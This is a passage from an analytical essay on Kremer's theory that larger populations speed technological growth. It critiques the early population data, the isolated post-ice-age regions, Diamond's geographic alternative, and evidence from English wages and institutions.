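Without weights, population size is a statistically significant predictor of growth by 4000 BC, but disasters interrupt the relation. Population size loses significance when the Roman Empire begins to decline, after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and China's population fell from 160 to 140 million as the Ming dynasty collapsed. With weights, it is significant at every date after 4000 BC.

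The regression can fit well overall and still be inaccurate for ancient times, because it measures errors in percentage points. Ancient growth was so slow that the predicted rate can be wrong by a factor of ten with little effect on the fit. The next table compares the growth rates implied by Kremer's coefficient with those in his data.

| Start of period | Population | Growth by the formula | Growth in Kremer's data |
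|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 3000 BC | 14 million | 0.007% | 0.066% |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.026% | 0.139% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.089% | 0.056% |
| 600 | 200 million | 0.105% | 0.048% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |

Early farming populations grew five to thirteen times as fast as the formula implies, and population in the first millennium AD grew about half as fast as it implies. Kremer's evidence for acceleration before modern times was that average growth doubled after the year 1, from 0.037 to 0.073 percent a year. If the comparison starts in 5000 BC instead of 10,000 BC, growth before the year 1 averages 0.071 percent, and the acceleration disappears. Population rose from 5 million in 5000 BC to 545 million in 1600, but on these figures it grew about as fast late in that period as early in it.

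### How good the early figures are

Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). The atlas's figures for dates after 200 BC are sums of regional estimates based mainly on written records, such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Its earlier figures rely on archaeology and anthropology.

The sharpest criticism of these numbers comes from Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. That undermines the table above as much as Kremer's regressions, since the misfit for early farmers comes from the same paragraph. Garfinkel also notes that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

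A modest error in the population estimate for the year 1 is enough to turn the apparent acceleration into a slowdown. If the true figure was 255 million instead of 170 million, which is 50 percent higher, growth averaged 0.042 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.034 percent a year from then to 1500.

Kremer argued that random errors in the population data work against his theory, because they hide the tendency of larger populations to grow faster. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth up to that date looks too slow and growth after it too fast, so a small population seems to grow quickly. A pattern that shows through such errors is therefore probably real. Kremer also considered whether McEvedy and Jones had built a theory into their numbers. He found that, if anything, they imagined population leaping after a great invention and then levelling off, which differs from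 his model.

This defence covers only errors that are independent of each other. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane disputed that they are independent in a 2023 article, *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*. He argued that many entries in the atlas are little more than guesses, that its authors often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, and that their rounding produces errors that are not random. If historians gave a society a larger population because they thought it was richer or more inventive, a regression linking population to technology may only reflect that reasoning.

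Archaeologists have tried to measure ancient populations more directly by counting radiocarbon dates. More people leave behind more charcoal, bones and seeds, so a century with many dated samples probably had more people than one with few. Garfinkel collected several such series and considered them better grounded than the guesses in the atlas. The series tend to show population growth surging within a particular millennium in each region, which the archaeologists generally attribute to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel thought this pattern fitted distinct jumps slightly better than a smooth hyperbola.

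Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in his reply that radiocarbon counts have their own weakness, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. A village that builds in timber and stores grain may leave more datable remains per person than a band of foragers, so the count could show a surge in population that never happened. Christiano also noticed that the supposed turning point came at a different time in each series, in most cases after farming had already begun, with no clear reason for growth to take off just then. Garfinkel accepted much of this and estimated about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon series are practically useless for settling the question.

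Genetic data are even less useful. Geneticists can estimate an "effective" population size from the diversity of people's DNA, and Garfinkel had hoped it would at least rise and fall with the actual population. Another reader objected that the two can move in opposite directions. If a tribe with better farming wipes out its neighbours and takes their land, the number of people may rise while genetic diversity collapses. Garfinkel agreed that this was probably right.

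### One jump or a long acceleration

Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth fits the record at least as well. He did not claim to have shown that this happened. His main point was that nobody knows much about growth before modern times.

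Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration, and illustrated the problem with a calculation. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 0 was too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it by about 100 over the previous ten thousand years. That is not far from the usual estimates, so the figures would no longer be evidence of acceleration.

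Christiano drew a different conclusion. If we cannot decide from the data, he argued, we have to ask which explanation was more plausible beforehand, and he favoured continuous acceleration with a lot of random variation. The main alternative describes history as three exponentials, one each for foragers, farmers and industrial societies. Its extra parameters, such as the three growth rates, make it easier to fit any data, so it should have to fit much better before we prefer it. Christiano thought it fits worse after 1500, when the growth rate kept rising instead of settling at a new level. He also suspected that people take the three-part story seriously only because farming and industry are traditionally seen as revolutions, a view no more reliable than the population figures.

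Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a clean switch from one exponential to another, especially when it spreads from country to country. Growth in those centuries also had an unusual cause, the recent arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. He thought the traditional account had some basis. Foragers who keep moving can accumulate few tools and animals, and farmers depend on land and the energy in plants in a way that industrial societies do not, so he found it easy to imagine each way of life having its own growth rate.

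Part of the disagreement is about how to weigh the evidence. Population doubled fewer than seven times in the roughly 11,500 years from 10,000 BC to 1500, and more than four times in the five centuries since. Christiano reasons as if growth tends to accelerate after a certain number of doublings, so the recent centuries, which show acceleration, provide a large part of the evidence. Another participant in the discussion observed that Garfinkel's regressions assume growth tends to accelerate after a certain number of years, which gives far more weight to the long flat stretch before 1500.

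Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel mostly tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer had found, but any B above 0 gives faster than exponential growth. Roodman's own fit to world output since 10,000 BC gives a B of about 0.55. Evidence against a B of 1 therefore counts against Kremer's simplest equation but is only weak evidence against acceleration in general.

Garfinkel accepted this. When he fitted the equation to population up to 1700, the plausible values of B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes 1 and includes 0, which would mean plain exponential growth. He added that, with accurate data, he would count the theory as consistent with the years from 5000 BC to 1700 if the estimate were not significantly below 0.5. The range only just reaches that value. So even on the broader version of the question, these figures give the long acceleration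 little support, though they do not refute it.

Roodman also complained that most of this debate lacked an explicit model of the errors. Any curve fits any data if the errors may take whatever values are needed. A wrong curve can be recognized by a pattern in its errors. For example, a curve that levels off in 1950 will be too low for every year since. Kremer did check for such patterns, although his results were not entirely reassuring. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when the errors of neighbouring periods are unrelated, was 1.10 in his main regression. When he fitted separate lines before 200 BC and after 1970, the statistic rose to 1.73 for the years in between.

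Roodman agreed with Garfinkel more than his criticism suggests. He thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and his favourite part of Garfinkel's study was the radiocarbon evidence that farming sped up growth at different times in different regions. Holden Karnofsky had relied on the accelerating pattern in his own writing about this century. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he called the pattern a reasonable though ambiguous fit to the data.

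The economic historian Anton Howes suggested how both descriptions could be partly right. Each improvement, such as the tractor, brings large gains to the first farmers who adopt it, smaller gains to later ones, and none once every farm has it. The sum of these gains looks like smooth growth when improvements follow each other closely, and like stagnation with occasional jumps when they come far apart. On this view, the question is why improvements began to arrive more often, and the shape of the total curve is little help in answering it.

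### Slow growth first, a hyperbola later

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds both a long acceleration and a jump. He used a newer set of estimates, which for the years before 1800 come from a Dutch database called HYDE. The straight line in 1/p described in the previous section fits his data only from about 1700. Before that he finds two slower phases.

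From 10,000 to 3000 BC, population in his data grew exponentially, at about 0.036 percent a year, which means a doubling every 1,900 years or so. If it had continued in this way, about 200 million people would be alive today. After 3000 BC growth gradually sped up. Yakovenko describes both phases with a single equation, in which the growth rate has a fixed part and a part proportional to population:

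growth in percent per year = 0.036 + 0.092 × population in billions

For a population of a few million, the second part is negligible and growth is practically exponential. The two parts become equal at about 390 million people, which his curve reaches in 1191. If this equation had continued to hold, there would be about 800 million people today, and the singularity would come in 3130.

Instead, the data turn sharply upwards. Yakovenko's curves for the earlier and later periods cross in 1693, when the yearly increase in population becomes roughly four times as large. From then on the coefficient on population is about 0.38, much closer to Kremer's 0.524. Kremer's simple model, which keeps research productivity constant throughout history, cannot produce such a change. Yakovenko attributes it to the industrial revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels. The date fits that explanation poorly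 because, as Garfinkel points out, coal made little difference to world growth until the nineteenth century. The new crops from the Americas fit the timing better.

Kremer's main regression could not have detected the fixed part of this equation. Its intercept was close to zero, but the standard error was 0.036 percentage points, the same as Yakovenko's fixed growth rate. The weighted version is far more precise and rules out a fixed rate of that size for the whole record. It can do so because two periods before 25,000 BC, with almost no growth, make up 97 percent of the time it covers. Together, the two results suggest that the growth rate rose a great deal when people took up farming, or shortly before, and then changed rather little for thousands of years.

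Reconstructions differ on how fast the population grew early on. Yakovenko's curve gives about 49 million people for 3000 BC, and Kremer's table gives 14 million. Both start from nearly the same population in 10,000 BC, so over those seven thousand years the population grows about elevenfold in Yakovenko's series and less than fourfold in Kremer's. The steady exponential growth in the early phase may also be an artifact of how the figures were compiled. Compilers with only a few estimates, thousands of years apart, may have filled the gaps by assuming a constant growth rate, and a curve fitted to their figures would then show exponential growth. Kremer raised this possibility about his own source.

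After 2000 the data no longer fit the hyperbola, and Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations already projects 8.3 billion for 2026, although he fitted the World Bank's slightly lower figures.

### What the correlation says about cause

World population grew faster in the nineteenth century than before 10,000 BC, and no plausible correction to the early figures would change that. The record therefore firmly rules out the account in which technology improved at a constant rate and population kept up with it. If technology was what limited population, something must have made technology advance faster.

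It is much harder to tell whether the number of people caused growth to speed up, because the population at any date is itself the result of all earlier growth. Imagine that a new source of energy raised the growth rate tenfold in 1800 and that the number of inventors had no effect on growth. The population would be small and grow slowly before 1800, then be larger and grow fast afterwards. A regression over the whole period would show a strong positive relation between size and growth, although size caused none of it. Kremer also checked his results against significance thresholds designed for data of this kind, but such thresholds only help rule out chance, not another cause.

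Kremer checked whether any steadily rising quantity would explain population growth as well as the size of the population does. The calendar year explains almost nothing, since it rises by the same amount every year while population growth keeps accelerating. However, a quantity that grows exponentially at the right speed can displace population in the regression. Kremer replied that few economic variables grew exponentially for so long. That makes it unlikely that a single rival explains a million years of growth, but it is less persuasive against a combination of causes, such as farming in one era and trade, printing and coal in another.

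Kremer conceded that a series of particular events might also explain the data without any effect of population, but asked why anyone would prefer such a list to one simple theory that fits. His argument would be strong if the theory fitted each era well, but it is weaker when the fit depends mostly on the contrast between the Stone Age, the farming millennia and the last three centuries, because a short list of events would also produce three levels of growth.

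If better population figures showed that growth accelerated between the rise of farming and 1700, they would support the theory. They still could not settle the question of cause, because all 37 observations come from a single world history in which population, knowledge, trade and institutions grew together. Settling it would require several populations that began with similar technology but different numbers of people, and then had no contact for thousands of years. Kremer looked for such populations in the lands that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age.

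## Regions cut off from each other after the ice age

During the last ice age, the sea was more than 400 feet lower than today, and people could walk from Siberia to Alaska and from Australia to Tasmania. When the ice melted, around 10,000 BC, the sea covered these land bridges. Contact almost ended between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Flinders, which is small and lies north-east of Tasmania, probably became an island only 8,700 years ago.

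Kremer treats this as a natural experiment, an event that happens to divide people into groups much as an experimenter would. He assumes that all five regions started with similar technology and the same population density. Larger regions then had more people, and so more potential inventors, and should have had more advanced technology when Columbus's voyage restored contact. If population does not affect the pace of technological progress, land area should make no difference.

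| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 |

Kremer's ranking of technology follows the same order, with the Old World first. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but they lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

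Tasmania was as densely populated as Australia, or even more so. But Kremer replies that more than half of Australia is desert with less than 30 centimetres of rain a year, while most of Tasmania has a fairly favourable climate. Relative to the quality of its land, Tasmania therefore probably had fewer people than Australia.

### The odds of 1 in 24

Four regions can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. If technology were unrelated to land area and every ranking were equally likely, the chance that the ranking by technology would match the ranking by land area would be 1 in 24. Adding Flinders Island as a fifth region lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

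These odds compare Kremer's theory only with pure chance. A rival theory might hold that large continents have more plants worth farming, and that this alone decides how far technology gets. That theory would also make the observed order likely, so the order would not help us choose between the two. If a rival theory would produce the observed order half the time, that order is at most twice as likely under Kremer's theory.

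Flinders Island adds little evidence in any case, because a drought can wipe out a tiny group that has nowhere to go, however inventive its members are. In *The archaeology of isolation?*, Sim surveyed the smaller islands around Flinders and concluded that the people stranded on Flinders had no boats. They survived for roughly 5,000 years and disappeared between about 4,500 and 4,000 years ago, when the climate shifted, bringing droughts and fires to south-eastern Australia. People disappeared from Kangaroo Island at a similar time.

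The order also depends on which regions count as separate. Kremer includes sub-Saharan Africa in the Old World because there was some contact across the Sahara, though he calls that contact extremely limited. Counted separately, sub-Saharan Africa would not fit the order, because it has less land than the Americas but its smiths worked iron, which nobody in the Americas smelted.

### What the equation predicts for each region

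Kremer also used his model to predict actual densities. In the simple model 1/p falls by the same amount, c, every year. Multiplying by a region's land area T turns this into a rule about land per person:

land per person after t years = land per person at the start − c × T × t

Land per person therefore falls twice as fast in a region twice as large. Kremer starts every region at the world's average density in 10,000 BC, about 0.031 people per square kilometre, or 32.5 square kilometres per person. He then chooses c so that the Old World reaches its actual density in 1500, when there were 0.2 square kilometres per person, 32.3 less than in 10,000 BC.

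The Americas have 46 percent as much land as the Old World, so their land per person falls by 46 percent as much as the Old World's, or 14.8 square kilometres. That leaves 17.7 square kilometres per person, a density of 0.056 people per square kilometre. Kremer's figure is 0.36, more than six times as high. The rule gives 0.034 for Australia and 0.031 for Tasmania, both close to his figures.

Kremer was surprised that such a crude model fits this well. But the Old World's density is an input to the model, and the predictions for Australia and Tasmania are barely above the starting density he assumed, so only the prediction for the Americas really tests the equation.

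The value of c is also a problem. It implies that population grows by 3.35 percent a year for every billion people, over six times the 0.524 that Kremer estimated from world population. At that rate, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4 percent a year in 1500 and would have become infinite about 73 years later. In Kremer's data, world population grew by 0.25 percent a year in the sixteenth century.

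He suggests several reasons for the discrepancies, including differences in land quality, in the date of separation and in how fast ideas spread within a region. If 10 million people were alive in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, and sub-Saharan Africa is treated as a separate region, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

### Newer population estimates

Kremer took his figure of 14 million for the Americas from McEvedy and Jones's atlas and acknowledged that it was at the low end of estimates. Low estimates usually rely on colonial censuses, which began late. Europeans reached Mexico in 1519, but its first comprehensive census dates from 1568, after decades of epidemics. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the population of the Americas fell by 90 percent in the century after contact.

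Researchers estimated that 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, with the middle half of their results between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, added them up in every possible combination and took the median. They left out no estimate and did not judge their quality, so an old guess counts as much as an estimate based on a careful excavation. The estimates for Hispaniola range from 60,000 people to 8 million. Other well-known totals for the Americas are about 40 million, 54 million and 112 million.

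Estimates for Australia have risen even more. In the early twentieth century, the anthropologist Radcliffe-Brown proposed a population of 250,000 to 300,000. Later writers kept repeating this range, although he thought it almost certainly too low. *Large size of the Australian Indigenous population prior to its massive decline* (Williams, Tobler and colleagues, 2024) sets aside colonial observations and combines radiocarbon dates, genetic data and estimates of how many people the land could feed. Its median estimate for 1788 is 2.51 million.

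The smallpox epidemic that followed the first British ships may have killed more Australians than Kremer's figure for the whole continent's population. James Cook University's *Modelling reveals Sydney's 1789 smallpox outbreak killed as many as 220,000* gives that number as the possible toll. Some researchers think the disease was chickenpox, which would imply a smaller population before the outbreak. The estimate by Williams and colleagues also relies on land productivity, so it could be too high, because land can feed more people than live on it.

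*Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024) works backwards from the few hundred Aboriginal survivors of 1831. Its estimates range from 3,848 to 12,106 people, depending on the assumptions about disease and lost hunting grounds.

The next table shows these numbers divided by Kremer's land areas. The ranges in the last column are the middle half of results for the Americas, a 75 percent interval for Australia, and the lowest and highest model results for Tasmania.

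| Region | Density by Kremer's equation | Kremer's figure | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 0.056 | 0.36 | 1.6 (1.2 to 2.0) |
| Australia | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.57) |
| Tasmania | 0.031 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.06 to 0.18 |

On the newer figures, the regions keep the same order, and Tasmania now falls below Australia, though their ranges overlap slightly. The equation does much worse, with a prediction for the Americas that is too low by a factor of 28, or 18 if the population was 40 million instead of 60.5 million. Kremer counted it as a success that population density in Australia had barely risen above its starting level, but the newer figures show a tenfold rise.

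If Australian foragers could live at 0.33 people per square kilometre, foragers elsewhere may have been more numerous in 10,000 BC than Kremer assumed. Starting every region at 0.3 predicts the right density for Australia, but it implies a world population of 39 million in 10,000 BC, about ten times Kremer's figure. The predicted density for the Americas would still be only 0.53, a third of the newer estimate, and the prediction for Tasmania would be too high.

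In *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology*, Collins objects, much as Guinnane does, that McEvedy and Jones let a society's level of culture influence their population figures. The newer estimates depend less on such judgements, so it is more impressive that the order is the same.

### Plants, animals and the shape of continents

The best-known rival explanation is the geographer Jared Diamond's argument in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia had an early advantage in plants and animals that people could domesticate. Farming then allowed dense populations, cities and specialized crafts. He added that because Eurasia stretches from east to west, a crop can spread far without meeting a different climate or day length. Africa and the Americas stretch from north to south, and Diamond thought this was why the wheel and writing never spread from Mesoamerica to South America.

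Chira, Gray and Botero (2024), in *Geography is not destiny*, tested the claim about orientation in two steps. They first compared 1,094 traditional societies with their neighbours on 54 customs, such as the main way of getting food or the type of house. After allowing for common ancestry and for borrowing from other neighbours, they found that societies were less likely to share a custom if their climates differed or the land between them was hard to cross, with difficulty of travel mattering more than climate.

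They then measured these barriers around 16 areas where people first domesticated plants or animals, both for nearby societies and for societies at least 2,500 kilometres away. Climate does affect what people borrow, but the barriers were not consistently lower in Eurasia, whether measured with the modern climate or with reconstructions for 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. The Fertile Crescent in the Middle East, Diamond's main example of rapid spread, had higher barriers than several other areas because deserts surround its river valleys.

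The argument about species is stronger. By Diamond's count in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, people domesticated 13 kinds of large animal in Eurasia and only one in South America. Olsson and Hibbs (2004), in *Geography, Biogeography and Why Some Countries are Rich and Others Poor*, found that such differences, together with geography, largely account for when each region took up farming. In their model, which *Another, Simpler Look* summarizes, a larger continent has more species suitable for farming. Land area therefore predicts technology in their theory as well as in Kremer's, so the odds of 1 in 24 mean little.

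Riahi (2023) attributes the difference in animals between regions to human migration. People leaving Africa passed through Eurasia first. Animals there had time to adapt to humans, which later made them easier to domesticate. Elsewhere, more of the large species died out. This cause need not be related to land area.

The date of settlement is a weaker alternative explanation. People reached the Americas between 20,000 and 15,000 years ago, according to Koch and colleagues, and had lived in Australia for at least 30,000 years before that. If longer settlement led to better technology, Australia should have been ahead of the Americas, but it was behind. Late settlement could still help explain why the Americas were behind the Old World, because the first arrivals may not have filled the land by 10,000 BC. But a smaller starting population would lower Kremer's prediction for the Americas, which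 is already far too low.

New Guinea, which Kremer does not discuss as a separate case, is difficult to explain by land area. It was joined to Australia during the ice age and has about a tenth of Australia's land. Yet its people took up farming, probably independently, and Williams and colleagues cite an average density of 4.4 people per square kilometre for its shifting cultivators, close to Kremer's average for the Old World. New Guineans had contact with Indonesia, but Australians were not fully isolated either. Diamond notes in *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (1993) that dogs reached Australia from Asia about 3,500 years ago and that people traded across the strait from New Guinea. Australians could have learned of farming from their neighbours, yet they still lived by foraging, which suggests that climate and suitable plants mattered more here than the number of inventors.

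Geography explains much less of the technological gap between Australia and Tasmania. Neither had farming, and Diamond, in a 1993 article that Kremer cites, found that every Tasmanian habitat has a match in south-eastern Australia, 150 miles to the north. One reason he gives for the gap is that Australia had more potential inventors. He also mentions that Australia had hundreds of tribes and Tasmania about nine, so there were more groups in Australia that might adopt a new tool. But part of the gap arose because Tasmanians stopped making some tools they had once made, which is different from inventing slowly.

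### Britain and Japan

Kremer also discusses Britain and Japan, which were less completely isolated. The sea cut Britain off from the continent around 5500 BC, and Britain fell behind technologically. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Japan's early inhabitants also lost their land connection to Asia. Kremer describes them as very primitive, living in pits or caves without tools of bone or horn, until immigrants brought more advanced technology from the mainland.

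Ancient DNA has since confirmed that Britain's first farmers came from the continent. But farming spread across Europe from the Middle East, and Britain lies at the far end of that route, so farming would have arrived late even without the Channel. Denmark, which has always been joined to the continent by land, took up farming at about the same time as Britain.

Kremer's description of Japan, taken from a 1987 encyclopaedia, is out of date. Archaeologists have found Japanese pottery about 16,000 years old, among the oldest anywhere, and many bone and antler tools from the millennia after the seas rose. Chira and colleagues also included Japan in their initial list of 19 proposed centres of domestication, although they left it out of their test because it is an island. Metalworking and rice farming in flooded fields did come from the mainland, so Japan still shows how much a small region can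 gain from contact. But it is no longer a good example of a small population that invented little.

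## England, China and the timing of industrialization

Sustained growth began in Britain, which had far fewer people than China or India. Kremer cites a population of 140 million for China in 1650, while Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, give 5.3 million for England in 1660. If more people produce more ideas, one would expect the steam engine to have come from China.

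Kremer's main answer is that the relevant population includes all societies in contact with each other. The British of 1700 used paper and gunpowder, which the Chinese had invented. He also allows research productivity to differ between countries, as long as the differences are unrelated to population in the long run. That condition could fail if, for example, rulers of very large empires faced less competition and so had less reason to tolerate new methods.

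These answers are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test. If everyone in Eurasia belongs to one population, the theory does not predict which part of Eurasia will industrialize first. If research productivity can differ for any reason, the theory is compatible with both small inventive countries and large uninventive ones. Kremer's separate regressions for Europe, China and India do not help much. Population size was a statistically significant predictor of growth in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, before industrialization affected either. But regional populations tended to rise together over the long run, so the regressions cannot show whether technology in India improved because there were more people in India or because there were more people everywhere.

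Some predictions can still be tested. Before industrialization, countries with better technology should have had more people but not higher incomes. In a country with good records and long contact with its neighbours, technology should have improved very slowly at first and then gradually faster.

### Early farming and dense populations

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the prediction about population and incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Comparing technology with population directly would prove little, because population might have caused the technology, so they looked at how long ago each country took up farming. Countries that began farming earlier also had better transport and communications by the year 1000. Something else might have caused both early farming and dense population, so they also ran a version that used only the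 differences in timing due to the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication in each region.

Among the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, those with 1 percent more time since the start of farming had on average 1.34 percent more people per square kilometre, but only 0.16 percent more income per person, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The income figure is imprecise because the sample is so small. An effect of about 0.4 percent would also fit the data, but even that is only about a third of the effect on density. The version based on wild species covered 96 countries but measured only the effect on population density, which was larger, at 2.08 percent.

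The population figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, so Guinnane's criticism applies here too, and part of the link between early farming and population density could come from the atlas itself.

The advantage of an early start also shrank. In Ashraf and Galor's main estimates, which cover more countries, the effect on population density fell from 1.93 percent in the year 1 to 1.48 percent in 1000 and 1.09 percent in 1500. They attribute this to diminishing returns. Under Kremer's hyperbolic rule, the lead should tend to widen between isolated countries, because those with more people grow faster. The shrinking lead therefore fits his claim that ideas spread between countries, and counts against any version of the theory in which each country relies on its own inventors.

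Ashraf and Galor's results help explain how China could have advanced technology and a dense population without high incomes. Ashraf and Galor do not test whether the dense population produced more ideas.

### When English productivity began to grow

England has unusually long records of wages and population. In *From Malthus to Solow* (2009), Crafts and Mills used them to test whether population affected technological progress and found no evidence that it did. This is a problem for a national version of the theory, but a smaller one for Kremer's version. England had few people and could borrow ideas from the rest of Europe, so growth in its population should have had only a faint effect.

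Some of the 2009 results also changed when the same authors used yearly earnings instead of daily wages. In 2009 they had found that low wages did not raise the death rate, and that low wages reduced births only until the middle of the seventeenth century. In their 2020 paper, low earnings raised deaths until about 1760 and reduced births until well into the nineteenth century. They did not repeat the test for an effect of population on technology, and they note that theories differ even on the direction of that effect.

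Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated when English productivity started to rise. Their method relies on the fact that, if technology doesn't change, more workers on the same land earn lower wages. Between 1300 and 1450 plagues halved the population, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost the same as in 1300. If technology had improved, wages would have been higher at the same population. Later in the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which requires better technology.

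"When Did Growth Begin?" uses the Black Death to measure how strongly population affected wages in England, because the plague reduced the population for reasons unrelated to technology. The paper compares the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 capped wages. A 1 percent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 percent. The paper concludes that productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and by 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860.

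The method partly imposes the two sudden breaks in these results. Average growth in the model can change only twice, once in 1810 and once at some date between 1550 and 1800, so a gradual acceleration would also show up as steps. The date of the first step is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that it came before 1640 is 60 percent.

We can use Kremer's formula for world population growth to check roughly how well gradual acceleration fits. Multiplying the growth rates it predicts by 0.7 gives the productivity growth needed to keep wages constant.

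| Date | World population | Productivity growth per decade by Kremer's formula | Estimate for England |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 360 million | 1.3% | 0% (1250–1600) |
| 1700 | 610 million | 2.2% | 2% (1600–1800) |
| 1850 | 1.2 billion | 4.4% | 5% (1810–1860) |

The formula comes close in the last two rows, although 4.4 percent is too high for 1850 because land had become less important in production by then. It fits poorly before 1600. Growth of 1.3 percent per decade from 1300 to 1630 would have made wages about 50 percent higher at the same population. Bouscasse and colleagues cannot quite rule out such slow progress, because bad luck could have offset it. They estimate a range of −1 to 2 percent per decade for underlying growth before 1600.

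Crafts and Mills's later estimates look more like a break. They calculated how fast the English population could grow without lowering wages, and got 0.4 percent a year for 1570 to 1760 and 1.5 percent for 1761 to 1850. This maximum rate nearly quadrupled, whereas Kremer's simple rule implies a rise of about two thirds, because world population grew by about that much between the middles of the two periods.

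Other estimates differ. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues found slow but steady growth in British output per person from 1270 onwards, which fits a gradual account of industrialization. In Gregory Clark's series, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues found that productivity almost doubled between 1500 and 1850.

### People and the reward for invention

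In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), Charles Jones tries to work out how much of the rise in invention was due to population. His model combines the general research equation with parents' choice of how many children to have. He sets the crowding exponent at 3/4 and the knowledge exponent at 1/2. In the model, inventors receive a share of total output, and the same share of workers looks for new ideas. Jones then calculates the share needed in each period for the model to reproduce the history of world population.

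In his simulation, people in the twentieth century found about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year as people did between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. The table splits this increase into three factors, which multiply to give the total.

| Period | Effect of more people | Effect of a larger reward | Effect of existing knowledge | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
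| 5000 BC–year 0 | 1.4 | 27 | 1.1 | 39 |
| 1000–1500 | 27 | 17 | 2.3 | 1,027 |
| 1500–1900 | 38 | 39 | 2.6 | 3,834 |
| 1900–2000 | 108 | 245 | 4.2 | 110,467 |

Between 1500 and 1900, population and the reward mattered about equally, and in the twentieth century the reward mattered more. Jones interprets the reward as property rights in a broad sense, including patents, prizes and the general security of business, but he did not measure any of these. He chose values for the reward that, together with population, make the model match the data, and he assumed that it was 5 percent of output in the twentieth century.

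Some of the resulting values are hard to believe. The reward is zero from 500 BC to AD 600, so in the model nobody in classical Greece, the Roman Empire or Han China invents anything. It is also zero from 1600 to 1700, when Bouscasse and colleagues find that English productivity started to grow. World population stagnated in the first half of that century because of wars, but in the model this appears as a lack of new ideas combined with a temporary fall in productivity.

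Jones also simulated a history in which the reward stayed at its nineteenth-century value of 0.4 percent. The industrial revolution still happened, but more than 300 years later. He concludes that, for the values he considers plausible, some industrial revolution was inevitable, but it could have come at a different time. That conclusion depends on the gains from ideas being strong enough to overcome the scarcity of land. If they are too weak, technology and population in the model keep growing, but income per person never takes off.

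Because the factors multiply, a better reward produces few additional ideas in a small population and many in a large one. Jones suggests this could help explain why earlier periods of progress, such as in ancient Rome and medieval China, died out. Population and institutions therefore reinforce each other in his model. However, the large effect of the reward in the twentieth century comes from a rising share of people doing research, not from a larger population.

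### Institutions and culture

Many economic historians attribute Britain's lead to its institutions. Douglass North and Barry Weingast pointed to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which the Crown shared power with Parliament and the common law courts. They argued that this made property secure and laid the foundation for growth.

England's productivity began rising before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which makes it hard to see the revolution as the original cause. In the simplest model of Bouscasse and colleagues, which leaves out capital and therefore gives higher growth rates, productivity rose by 34 percent between 1600 and 1680. It grew by 4.2 percent per decade from 1640 to 1680 and by 4.5 percent per decade from 1680 to 1810, so the revolution made little immediate difference. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson have an account that fits the dates better. They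 argue that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them in the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution.

Institutions of this kind affect research productivity, so they complement the population explanation and could help explain why China's much larger population did not give it the lead.

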